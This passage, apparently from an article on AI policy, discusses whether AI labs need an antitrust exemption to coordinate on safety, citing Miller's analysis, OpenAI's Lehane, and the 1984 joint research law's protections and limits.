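The labs may not need an antitrust exemption for most of what they want to do. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and gives them several options with different degrees of protection and oversight. Lehane says OpenAI doesn't expect to need a waiver. He points out that airlines may share sensitive information for safety reasons and that the Obama administration confirmed that companies may exchange information to defend against cyberattacks.

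A 1984 law on joint research offers further protection. If competitors notify the government of a joint research or testing project, courts must weigh its benefits against its harms, and successful plaintiffs can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The law suits shared safety tests well, but it generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict members' research outside the joint project. It would therefore offer little help to labs that agreed to limit their own capability research.
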